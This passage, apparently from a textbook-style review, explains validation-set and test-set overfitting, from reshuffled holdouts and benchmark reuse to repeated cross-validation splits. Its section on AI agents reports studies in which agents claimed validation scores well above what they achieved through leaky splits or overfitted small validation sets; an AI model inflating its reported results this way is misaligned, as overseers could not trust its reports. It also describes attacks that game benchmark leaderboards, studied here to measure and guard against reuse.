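With 50 trials and a final retraining, each holdout protocol took 51 fits and cross-validation took 251. Buturović gave all three protocols the same number of trials but not the same amount of computing, so the experiment can't show whether the extra 200 fits would have been more useful elsewhere. A team with only 100 images could bring its reported score much closer to the truth with five times the computation, without the 1,255 fits of a nested 5-by-5 procedure. Some optimism would remain, and the experiment doesn't show how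 much further a nested estimate would have reduced the error, because the cross-validation was flat and the separate test images were used only to check its score.

### A new validation split for every trial

Buturović found that reshuffling generally made the estimate worse. Estimation error was smaller with the fixed holdout than with the reshuffled one in 11 of 12 medical conditions, and in six of these the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Buturović saw no reason to reshuffle in this setting. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, had recommended reshuffling because it led to better models.

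The two results are compatible because reshuffling affects the score and the choice differently. With a fixed holdout, all configurations are evaluated on the same validation examples, so chance raises or lowers their scores largely together. If each trial draws a random 20% of the data, any two validation sets share on average only a fifth of their examples. Nagler and colleagues proved that, in large samples, the covariance between two configurations' errors also falls to a fifth. In the leaf example with 1,000 validation photographs, this would reduce a correlation of 0.75 to 0.15. The optimism would rise from 1.4 points to 2.6 because chance would affect each configuration's score more independently.

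If the scores of every pair of configurations were equally correlated, reshuffling would also make the choice worse, because luck shared by all configurations on a fixed validation set doesn't change their ranking. But similar configurations tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose low learning rates are best for the leaf network, but the fixed validation set contains, by chance, many photographs that such networks get wrong. Every configuration with a low learning rate then gets a poor score, and tuning selects a high one. If each trial has its own validation set, some of the good configurations will probably get a fair or lucky score. Nagler and colleagues describe this as hedging.

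Reshuffling can also let a bad configuration score well by chance. The theory and simulations show that it helps when the best configurations are only slightly better than the rest and the errors are weakly correlated across the search space. It hurts when the true differences are easy to detect, or when the errors are so strongly correlated that a fixed split raises or lowers all the scores together. With cross-validation, reshuffling makes almost no difference, because every example is used for validation once however the folds are drawn.

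On the tabular datasets, models tuned for AUROC with a reshuffled holdout performed about as well as models tuned with five-fold cross-validation, and tuning used a fifth as many fits per configuration. But when Nagler and colleagues tuned for log loss, reshuffling usually made results worse on small datasets.

In Schneider and colleagues' runs that tuned for AUROC on a holdout, reshuffling increased the gap between validation and test scores by 0.055 but brought the chosen model 0.006 closer to the best one tried. An improvement of 0.006 could easily have gone undetected in Buturović's experiment, because it is small compared with the uncertainty in most of the comparisons on 100 or 300 images. The measurements were more precise with 3,000 X-rays, and there fixed splits gave the better ResNet-18, by 0.003. So far there is no good evidence that reshuffling improves the choice of model for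 deep image classifiers. A team that reshuffles needs a separate test set even more than other teams do, because the winning model's validation score will be further from its true performance.

### AI agents that search over pipelines

AI agents based on language models can now do the tuning. An agent writes training code, runs it, checks the validation score and tries something else. It can change the whole pipeline, including how it splits the data.

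*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 22 past competitions from the website Kaggle. The agents scored their candidate solutions by five-fold cross-validation and submitted the one with the best score. Over 24 hours, one agent's validation results kept improving while its test results levelled off and even fell slightly. An agent wins a medal if its submission would have placed high enough among the human competitors. If the agents had submitted the candidate with the best test score, they would have won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of their attempts. This figure overstates how many medals they missed by choosing poorly, because the candidate with the best test score was partly lucky on the test.

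In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) found an explanation for the falling test results other than the apparent one, searching too long against one validation score. They first let the agents choose their own validation splits and report their own scores, and saw the same decline. Then they split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to pick the final submission. They hid the labels of the last two parts from the agents and computed all the scores themselves.

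Under this arrangement, test results kept improving for 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit it with raising the agents' average position on the human leaderboards by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. Picking the final submission on the untouched 10% was hardly better than using the 10% that had guided the search. If the agents had overfitted the search set, the untouched examples should have helped more. The researchers therefore blame inconsistent evaluation, including lucky splits, for the earlier decline. They had also seen bugs that produced perfect validation scores. But they changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from fixing the split and how much from taking the scoring away from the agents.

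*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) also points to inconsistent splits. It compares five ways of organising the search, with agents given 24 hours on each of 29 Kaggle tasks. The table gives average percentiles on the human leaderboards.

| How the agent searched | Submission with the best validation score | Submission with the best test score | Gap |
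|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Always refining the latest attempt | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Always refining the best attempt | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balancing good attempts against little-explored ones | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The independent attempts produced nearly the best submissions, but the validation scores were poor at identifying them. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that this is because each attempt designed its own validation split, so the scores weren't comparable. In a 12-hour test, they gave all the attempts a common starting point with a carefully designed split, and the gap fell from 5.4 points to 2.0. The chosen submissions did not improve, however, because the attempts became worse overall. The researchers haven't directly tested their hypothesis about the splits.

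An agent can also make the more basic mistake of choosing a split that leaks validation data into the training data. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents predicted financial outcomes over 20-day periods that overlapped from one time step to the next. In 28 runs, the agent held out random time steps for validation, which left near-copies of the validation data in the training data. In 26 of those runs, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one it achieved. When the instructions required a gap between the training and validation periods, no claim exceeded the achieved score by more than 0.049. Several agents based on the language models Claude Opus and Claude Fable noticed the leak without being told and chose a better split. A larger validation set would not have fixed the agents' leak, which is like the one Calle and colleagues found when they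 scattered images of the same kidney over different folds.

Agents can also overfit a validation score in the usual way when it is based on little data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and saw only the cross-validated error on those six. As it tried 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model is a small test, but a method accurate to 0.01 points would be unlikely to miss by 4 points.

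Hu and Tang studied how the amount of validation data affects language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, tried them on a set of questions, and kept the best version if it beat the current one. The researchers then tested the final instructions on 600 other questions. With 16 questions for selection, the final instructions' score on those questions was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points too high. The searches changed only the instructions, not the network's weights, but the selection step is the same as in tuning.

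Hu and Tang also examined two published tools that optimise instructions. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's reported gain on a task of sorting questions by type was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On school mathematics problems, its reported gain was 6.2 points for instructions that were actually 0.9 points worse. Yet GEPA's real gain on the sorting task was about the same with 16 validation questions as with 256. Each trial on the smaller set uses less of the budget, so GEPA had tried about ten times as many versions. The other tool, MIPROv2, chose from largely the same versions with either set, and its real gain on the sorting task was 11.4 points with the larger set and 5.8 with the smaller.

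Hu and Tang scored the starting and improved instructions on 64 fresh questions not used in selection, which required about a tenth more evaluations. This removed the average upward bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred fresh questions.

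## Whether a reused test set still ranks models correctly

An untouched test set corrects the optimism that comes from tuning on a validation set, but the test set of a popular benchmark is rarely untouched. Researchers publish their scores and others build on the ideas that scored well, so after a few years a whole field has been choosing among models with the same few thousand examples. The field is then using the test set as a validation set, even if each team used it only once.

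Some teams also tune directly on the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known examples. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually report scores on its 50,000 validation images because the official test labels aren't public. The official ImageNet example for the deep-learning library PyTorch tests the network on those images after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that scores best. The developers of the language model RoBERTa did much the same on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

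Laboratories share a test set mainly to compare models. If reuse raised every score by two points, the scores would be wrong but the models' ranking would not change. Reuse does more harm if it raises some scores more than others and so ranks a worse model first.

### Why theory predicts trouble

Reuse is adaptive when people choose their next model in light of earlier scores on the same test set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly this can go. Their attack works on a two-class test set with secret labels:

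1. Submit k lists of random labels, flipping a coin for each example.
2. Look at the k scores and discard every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each example, submit the label that most of the remaining lists chose.

The remaining lists scored above 50% by luck, with an average lead of about 0.4/√n on n examples. Each is therefore slightly more likely than not to have the right label for any given example, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. With about k/2 lists voting, the right label leads by an average of 0.56√(k/n) standard deviations, so

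$$\text{test accuracy} \approx \Phi\big(0.56\sqrt{k/n}\big),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, as before. With 4,000 examples and 1,000 lists, the final submission scores about 61%, whereas the best single list would score only about 52.6%. On new data the final submission is still right half the time, because it is made of coin flips.

The scores would be far more reliable if everyone had to finish their models before seeing any results. With 50,000 test examples, about 6,400 coin-flip lists fixed in advance would all score within one point of 50%, with 95% probability, whereas the attack needs only about 100 lists to inflate a score by one point. In general, the largest error among k models scored on n examples grows like √(log k/n) if people fix the models in advance, but it can grow like √(k/n) if they choose them adaptively.

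### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

To find out whether this happens in practice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two benchmarks that had been heavily used for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. They then tested existing models on the new images.

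Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The table shows seven of the CIFAR-10 models. Its last column comes from a calculation explained below.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank | New accuracy predicted by one shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 | (used for fitting) |
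| Shake-Shake with cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 6 | 5 | 92.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 | 90.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 | 85.7% |
| VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 | 84.8% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 | 77.4% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 | 73.0% |

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts. Let S be the original test set, D the source of images it represents, and S′ and D′ the same for the new test set. Writing A for accuracy,

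$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{overfitting to } S} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{shift in the data}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}.$$

The drops are too large to be due to chance, since the new scores have margins of error of only about one point. The models with the highest original scores, which were mostly newer, tended to lose the least accuracy. If overfitting had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Each point of improvement on the original test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

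Slightly harder images would produce this pattern. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration, every network has a level of skill and every image a level of difficulty. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}) - v,$$

with the same shift v for every network. Fitting v to the top network alone gives 0.45, and this one number predicts the other six new accuracies in the table to within about half a point. The model also explains why the weaker networks lost more. They had more images that they only just classified correctly.

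The ImageNet results show how easily the selection of photographs can cause such a shift and change a model's score. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of the new test set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed only in how readily the online workers had recognised each photograph as belonging to its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version that matched the original images most closely, 3.2 points lower on an easier version, and 2.1 points higher on the easiest.

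This evidence doesn't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's true accuracy by about the same amount. It also doesn't show that a reused test set can correctly rank models with similar scores. On ImageNet, the model that originally ranked first (82.9%) fell to third on the new images, and the one that ranked fourth (82.5%) rose to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images.

### Kaggle competitions

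A cleaner test requires a second test set from exactly the same source as the first. Kaggle, the competition website, creates one for every competition, usually by dividing the test examples at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part as they work, and scores on the private part decide the winner at the end. Because competitors get no feedback from the private part, they can adapt only to the public one.

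*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private test scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between the two scores was within two points and about as likely to be negative as positive. The most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test examples, and its scores showed little sign of overfitting even among the top 10% of submissions. In another, with about 60,000 public examples, the top submissions scored about one point higher on the public set than on the private set, a small difference but more than chance would usually produce.

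Five of the 34 competitions had much larger gaps. In one, the organisers confirmed that the public and private examples weren't a proper random split. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people. Of the other three, one had 90 public examples, and the other two had 209 and 100 private examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, but note that a reliable recommendation would need broader evidence.

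They deliberately left out changes in rank because, when hundreds of competitors have nearly equal scores, a small random difference can move someone many places without any overfitting. Their study supports the claim that scores on large test sets stay accurate under heavy reuse, but it doesn't show that the leader on the public part is the best.

Many fields have neither large test sets nor replications. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from wearable sensors, notes that evaluations in that field are smaller and more varied than in computer vision. It also reports that no known study has measured overfitting to the field's standard datasets.

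### Why reuse has done so little damage

One reason is that models tend to fail on the same examples. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Chance variation in the test images therefore raises or lowers their scores largely together. By the formula for correlated errors used earlier for tuning, this much agreement makes the optimism from picking the best model a little over a third smaller.

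Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models can be scored accurately on one test set. If people fixed the models in advance, 50,000 images would be enough to score about 257,000 models, with a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point. Accounting for the similarity between pairs of models quadruples that number. This helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the worst case arises when people choose models adaptively, and most of these figures assume they don't.

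Overfitting to a test set is also harder when there are many classes. With two classes, a score slightly above 50% gives some information about every label, but with 1,000 classes a random guess is almost always wrong, so its score gives much less information about any one image. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that, for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels, the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

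Real attackers have some knowledge. Feldman and colleagues used a good ImageNet model to narrow each image to its two most likely classes, which turns the task back into a two-class one. Their best attack still raised the score by only about 3 points after 5,000 submissions, whereas the coin-flip attack would gain about 7 points on a two-class test set of the same size. Many medical test sets have only two classes, so they lack the protection that more classes provide.

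The third explanation concerns how people use the scores. Blum and Hardt designed a scoring system for competitions, the Ladder, which reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far:

```
ladder(test_set, step):
    best = infinity
    for each submission f:
        error = error rate of f on test_set
        if error < best - step:
            best = error, rounded to the nearest multiple of step
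        report best
```

Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best error so far is 20%. Submissions with errors of 19.6% and 35% both get the answer "20%", while one with an error of 18.7% gets "19%". The reported error can fall only about 100 times, however many submissions people make, so the answers carry little information about individual test examples. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the reported best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. This bound grows very slowly with k.

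The coin-flip attack largely fails against the Ladder. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach, so only about log k of the k random lists get a new score, and a vote among so few lists gains little. When Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition with a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically, the ranking hardly changed.

Few benchmarks use the Ladder, but Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who respond only to clear improvements have the same effect. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this idea with AI agents that developed models for eight datasets, including ImageNet. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far did as well as, or better than, agents that saw the full validation score. The agents evidently did not need the detailed scores that could have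 allowed overfitting.

Bertran and colleagues also had another AI agent summarise each winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent with no access to the validation data could largely reproduce the result from that summary. A summary that short has room for details such as the architecture and learning rate, but not for the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

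This resilience depends on what people or agents are trying to do. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The short summaries did not reproduce those gains.

### Benchmarks with several scores

The Ladder argument assumes a single ranking. Language-model benchmarks often report separate scores for areas such as mathematics, coding and safety, and readers can weight them as they like. A model that sets no overall record may still set a record for some weighting, which means many more submissions get informative feedback.

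Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that increasing the number of criteria can remove the protection. The necessary test-set size grows only like log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but it has to grow like √k when that number is proportional to log k.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Each submission used a random rule to send each question to one of two existing models, and they then combined the submissions by majority vote. They split each benchmark's questions into two parts and got feedback on only one. A false winner is a submission that ranks first on that part but not on the other. When the feedback covered only new overall records, the attack produced a false winner in 49% of trials on average, ranging from under 1% on one benchmark to 76% on another. The average rose to 95% when the feedback included the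 task scores of every submission except those that an earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task.

These attacks were deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem. But the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle come from single-score rankings and may not apply to language-model leaderboards.

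### Tuning every model on the test set

Recht and colleagues could only infer how much earlier researchers had tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues did the tuning themselves and measured the effect. They used five benchmarks and eight networks on each. For each network, they carried out 30 runs, and in each run they:

1. drew a new random split into training, validation and test sets, with the last two about equal in size;
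2. trained the network with 30 random configurations;
3. picked the configuration with the best validation score, and separately the one with the best test score;
4. compared the test scores of the two.

Both choices come from the same 30 trained networks, so any difference is due to the choice alone. If λ_val and λ_test are the two chosen configurations, the inflation is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{test}}(\lambda_{\text{test}}) - A_{\text{test}}(\lambda_{\text{val}}),$$

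which can't be negative. The whole experiment took 36,000 fits and about 8,000 hours on graphics processors. The table gives the range across the eight networks, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation | Standard deviation between runs | Change in ranking if all networks tune on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (digits turned into one-dimensional signals) | 736 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 1.8 to 2.5 | None |
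| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 11,040 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | None |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 509 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 2.7 | None |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.4 | One neighbouring pair swapped |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | One neighbouring pair swapped |

Tuning on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts, and the same network came first on every benchmark. Two pairs of networks swapped places, but their scores were originally only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, well within the variation between runs.

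The extra tenth of a point from tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set did not carry over to new images. On the images that Recht and colleagues had collected, the networks tuned on the test set averaged 86.12% and those tuned on the validation set averaged 86.16%. Choosing by test score therefore did not make the networks worse.

Comparisons between models are unfair when only one is tuned on the test set. On RTE, BERT ranked fifth with a score of 67.9% when tuned on the validation set. Tuning it on the test set instead raised its score to 69.6%, enough to pass two models tuned on the validation set. Across the five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 networks could pass at least one competitor this way. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should disclose when they have tuned on the test set, so that others can compare models tuned the same way.

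The stable rankings are averages over 30 test sets, whereas a real benchmark has only one. Within a single run, switching every network to test-set tuning changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. Drawing a new split, with no network tuned on the test set, changed the order of more pairs, between 2.5 and 7.2. CIFAR-10 is also weak evidence that test-set tuning preserves rankings, because the performance of its eight networks mostly differed too much for tuning to reorder them.

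Every network in the experiment also got the same 30 random trials. Laboratories run different numbers of trials, and a search guided by earlier scores may overfit more than a random one. If configurations are equally good and their errors are independent, as in the earlier calculation, a laboratory that tries 500 configurations on a test set of 1,000 examples scores about 1.9 points higher than one that tries 10. With 50,000 examples the advantage is about 0.3 points, which could still decide first place in a close contest.

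## How much a result depends on the split, and what repeated splits measure

More pairs of networks swapped ranks when Fregonara and colleagues drew a new split than when they tuned every network on the test set. Researchers who all use one fixed split never see this effect, because all their published results come from the same division of the data. To find out how much it matters, they have to re-split an old benchmark and retrain old models on it.

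### Fixed splits and random splits

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, did this for part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Since 2002, researchers have usually compared taggers on the same split of a collection of Wall Street Journal articles, with sections 0 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for validation and 22 to 24 for testing. Gorman and Bedrick chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each with a claim to the best accuracy of its time, and six still ran. On the standard split, the six ranked in the same order as in the published results, and every difference was statistically significant.

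Gorman and Bedrick then drew 20 random splits of about the same proportions and retrained all six taggers on each. They did this once with the original labels and once with a large subset of the articles that an experienced annotator had relabelled. The table compares each tagger with the one ranked just above it.

| Taggers compared | Accuracy on the standard split | Splits on which the second was significantly better, original labels | The same, new labels |
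|---|---|---|---|
| TnT and Collins | 96.46%, 97.14% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins and LAPOS | 97.14%, 97.22% | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS and Stanford | 97.22%, 97.35% | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford and NLP4J | 97.35%, 97.42% | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J and Flair | 97.42%, 97.74% | 20 | 20 |

Most of the ranking held up across the repeated splits, but the Stanford tagger's 0.13-point lead over LAPOS on the standard split nearly vanished. NLP4J's lead was only 0.07 points on the standard split, but it lasted on almost every repeated split. The size of a lead on the standard split therefore did not reliably predict whether it would last.

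Gorman and Bedrick describe the Stanford tagger as overfitted to the standard split. The test set in that split may also have favored it by chance. They used a stricter significance threshold on the random splits to account for running 20 tests, so they would have missed some small but real advantages. Stanford fell behind LAPOS on only 2 of the 20 splits with the original labels but on 14 with the new ones, which is harder to reconcile with a real advantage.

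All six taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits. Gorman and Bedrick think this is because they shuffled individual sentences, which puts sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, for example, the word "asbestos" appears 15 times in a single training article but only once in the whole test set.

### New text is harder than a random split

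Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits make the test too easy. They trained models for seven language tasks and compared several ways of choosing the test examples:

- at random;
- by length, with the longest tenth of the sentences in the test set;
- by dissimilarity, with a test set made of one randomly chosen sentence and its nearest neighbours, so that the training data contains little like them;
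- from a new sample of similar text, such as another news agency's reports, the next day's tweets or the following year's headlines.

Because the test sets differ in difficulty, each model's reported score is the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model avoids. If the baseline is right 50% of the time and the model 90%, the score is 0.8. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Least similar | New sample |
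|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples in all seven tasks, and testing on the least similar sentences still overestimated it in four. The mean squared difference between estimated performance and performance on the new samples was 0.011 for the least similar sentences and 0.030 for random splits, but the swapped-words task accounts for more than half of each figure.

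The choice of test set also changed which design looked better. The tagger's final layer chose the labels for a whole sentence jointly. Removing this layer lowered the tagger's result on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930, a statistically significant improvement. Søgaard and colleagues admit that different annotators might explain the tagging results, though not those on the other tasks.

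These experiments don't contradict Gorman and Bedrick's. Random splits show how much a result depends on how one dataset was divided, and a team can average over as many of them as it can run. But random splits of the Wall Street Journal, however many, don't measure how a tagger performs on another agency's reports. Søgaard and colleagues therefore recommend several independently collected test sets, or deliberately difficult splits when those can't be collected.

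### How much precision repeated splits add

A team with only one dataset has to decide how many splits are worth running. Five folds are a common choice because they test every example once. Eve and colleagues found that further splits still help considerably, even though they seem to reuse the same information.

They measured this by drawing small study sets from large datasets. They drew 500 images from a set of 294,912 images of lymph-node tissue and trained networks to detect cancer. Each split used 300 images for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They used another 244,912 images to determine each network's true accuracy almost exactly, then measured how far its test score was from that. They repeated the whole experiment with 50 different study sets and calculated how much the error varied for one split and for averages of up to 20 splits. They did the same with networks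 that predict the star rating of a Yelp review, using 1,250 reviews at a time. The networks had fixed hyperparameters, and the validation examples were used only to choose which stage of each training run to keep.

Eve and colleagues express the result as a "sample gain", which is how many times larger the test set would have to be for a single split to be as precise as the average over repeated splits. A gain of 8 on 100 test images means the average is as precise as a single score on 800.

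| Task | Network | Gain from 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | 95% interval for 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer images | DenseNet121 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 5.7 to 11.9 |
| Cancer images | MobileNetV2 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 5.4 to 12.2 |
| Cancer images | WideResNet101 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 to 16.7 |
| Yelp reviews | BERT | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 5.2 to 11.1 |
| Yelp reviews | XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 | 7.9 to 16.7 |
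| Yelp reviews | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 to 9.8 |

A gain of 7.8 means the variance fell by about 87% and the typical error by nearly two-thirds. Using 20 splits instead of 5 requires four times as many fits, and it multiplied the gain by 1.7 to 3.1. The figures are rough, and simulations suggest that estimates from only 50 study sets tend to be 3% to 14% too high.

### Why more than five splits help

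The usual expectation comes from an approximation that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003. Let t be the share of the data in each test set, here 0.2. Two test sets drawn at random have on average a fifth of their examples in common. If all the networks made the same mistakes, two scores would be correlated only through those common examples, and the correlation would be t. By the variance formula for correlated scores, the gain from K splits would then be

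$$\text{gain} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,t}.$$

This is 2.8 for 5 splits and 4.2 for 20, and it can never exceed 1/t = 5.

But networks trained on different examples don't make exactly the same mistakes. Write r for the correlation between two networks' errors on the same example. The correlation between two scores is then roughly tr instead of t, and the gain becomes

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,t\,r}.$$

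On the cancer images, tr was between 0.03 and 0.10 for accuracy, so r was only about 0.14 to 0.48. The next table applies the formula to the leaf team's 10,000 photographs, with 2,000 in each test set, and shows how many test photographs a single split would need to match the average.

| Correlation between networks' errors (r) | 5 splits | 20 splits | Unlimited splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,600 | 8,300 | 10,000 |
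| 0.75 | 6,300 | 10,400 | 13,300 |
| 0.4 | 7,600 | 15,900 | 25,000 |

Repeated splits can make 10,000 photographs as informative as 25,000 because they test each photograph with several networks. Whether one network gets a photograph right is partly a matter of luck, so the share of networks that get it right is a steadier measure of how difficult the photograph is for the pipeline.

The benefit should be smaller for large datasets. As training data grows, networks trained on different splits may become nearly identical, and r would then approach 1 and the gain would return to the older approximation. The largest real training sets in the experiments had 3,000 reviews. In simulations with 1,000 training examples, ridge regression, a simple and stable method, had a gain of 4.1 after 20 splits and 4.8 after 200. A small neural network had a gain of 6.8 after 20 splits and 9.9 after 200. Gains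 were also low with 5 or 10 training examples, because each example has a large influence on the networks that train on it, which makes the results of different splits more closely related.

A team can estimate tr after three to five splits by checking whether its networks get the same examples wrong. If the estimate is close to t, more splits will add little. Eve and colleagues tried this rule on 243 simulated settings. None of the runs with estimates in the highest third reached a gain of 10 by the twentieth split.

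They also tried tuning inside each training set, which makes the procedure a form of nested cross-validation. In simulations, the small neural network's gain after 20 splits rose from 6.8 with fixed hyperparameters to 14.2 with a grid search over 12 configurations. The search chose different configurations on different splits, so the networks made less similar mistakes. The gain is relative to a single split of the same procedure, which may be noisier when it includes tuning, so a larger gain doesn't mean that tuning made the final score more precise.

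### Average score and number of wins

Averaging over repeated splits also ranked the networks more reliably. With 400 images for training and validation, MobileNetV2's true accuracy was 3.9 points higher than WideResNet101's. A single split ranked it higher in 78% of the study sets, and the average of 20 splits did so in all of them. Its true advantage over DenseNet121 was only 0.34 points, and the share of study sets that ranked it higher rose from 46% with a single split to 70% with the average of 20, counting ties as failures.

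The Yelp results show that a network with higher average accuracy can still lose most individual comparisons. With 3,000 reviews for training and validation, BERT's true accuracy was 0.56 points higher than XLM-RoBERTa's on average, but only because XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly. XLM-RoBERTa was usually more accurate when it did train properly, so a single split ranked BERT first in only 24% of the study sets. The average of 20 splits ranked BERT first in 56%.

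Bouthillier and colleagues' rule of counting wins would favour XLM-RoBERTa here, while comparing averages would favour BERT. A team that can recognise a failed run and start again has good reason to prefer XLM-RoBERTa, but one that trains once and deploys the resulting model may be better off with BERT.

### Why the usual standard error is too small

Eve and colleagues subtracted each network's true accuracy from its score, so their gains cover only chance variation in the test examples, not variation in the quality of the networks themselves. If the leaf team happened to collect 10,000 unusually uninformative photographs, every split would produce somewhat poor networks, and averaging over splits would not reveal the problem.

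People have long objected to the usual error bars on cross-validated scores, partly because the method behind them assumes that the fold scores are independent. It divides the standard deviation of the k fold scores by √k. But in five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three of their four folds, and each test fold is part of the other four training sets.

We can see the effect by writing out the variance of the average error. Suppose there are n examples in folds of m. Let σ² be the variance of the error on a single example, ω the covariance between the errors on two examples in the same fold, and γ the covariance between the errors on two examples in different folds. Adding up all the variances and covariances and dividing by n² gives

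$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2+\frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega+\frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma.$$

The first term is the variance for independent errors. The other two have much larger coefficients, so even tiny covariances matter. If the leaf team's networks have a 10% error rate, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. A correlation of just 0.0001 between the errors on every pair of photographs would double the variance and raise the standard error to 0.42 points.

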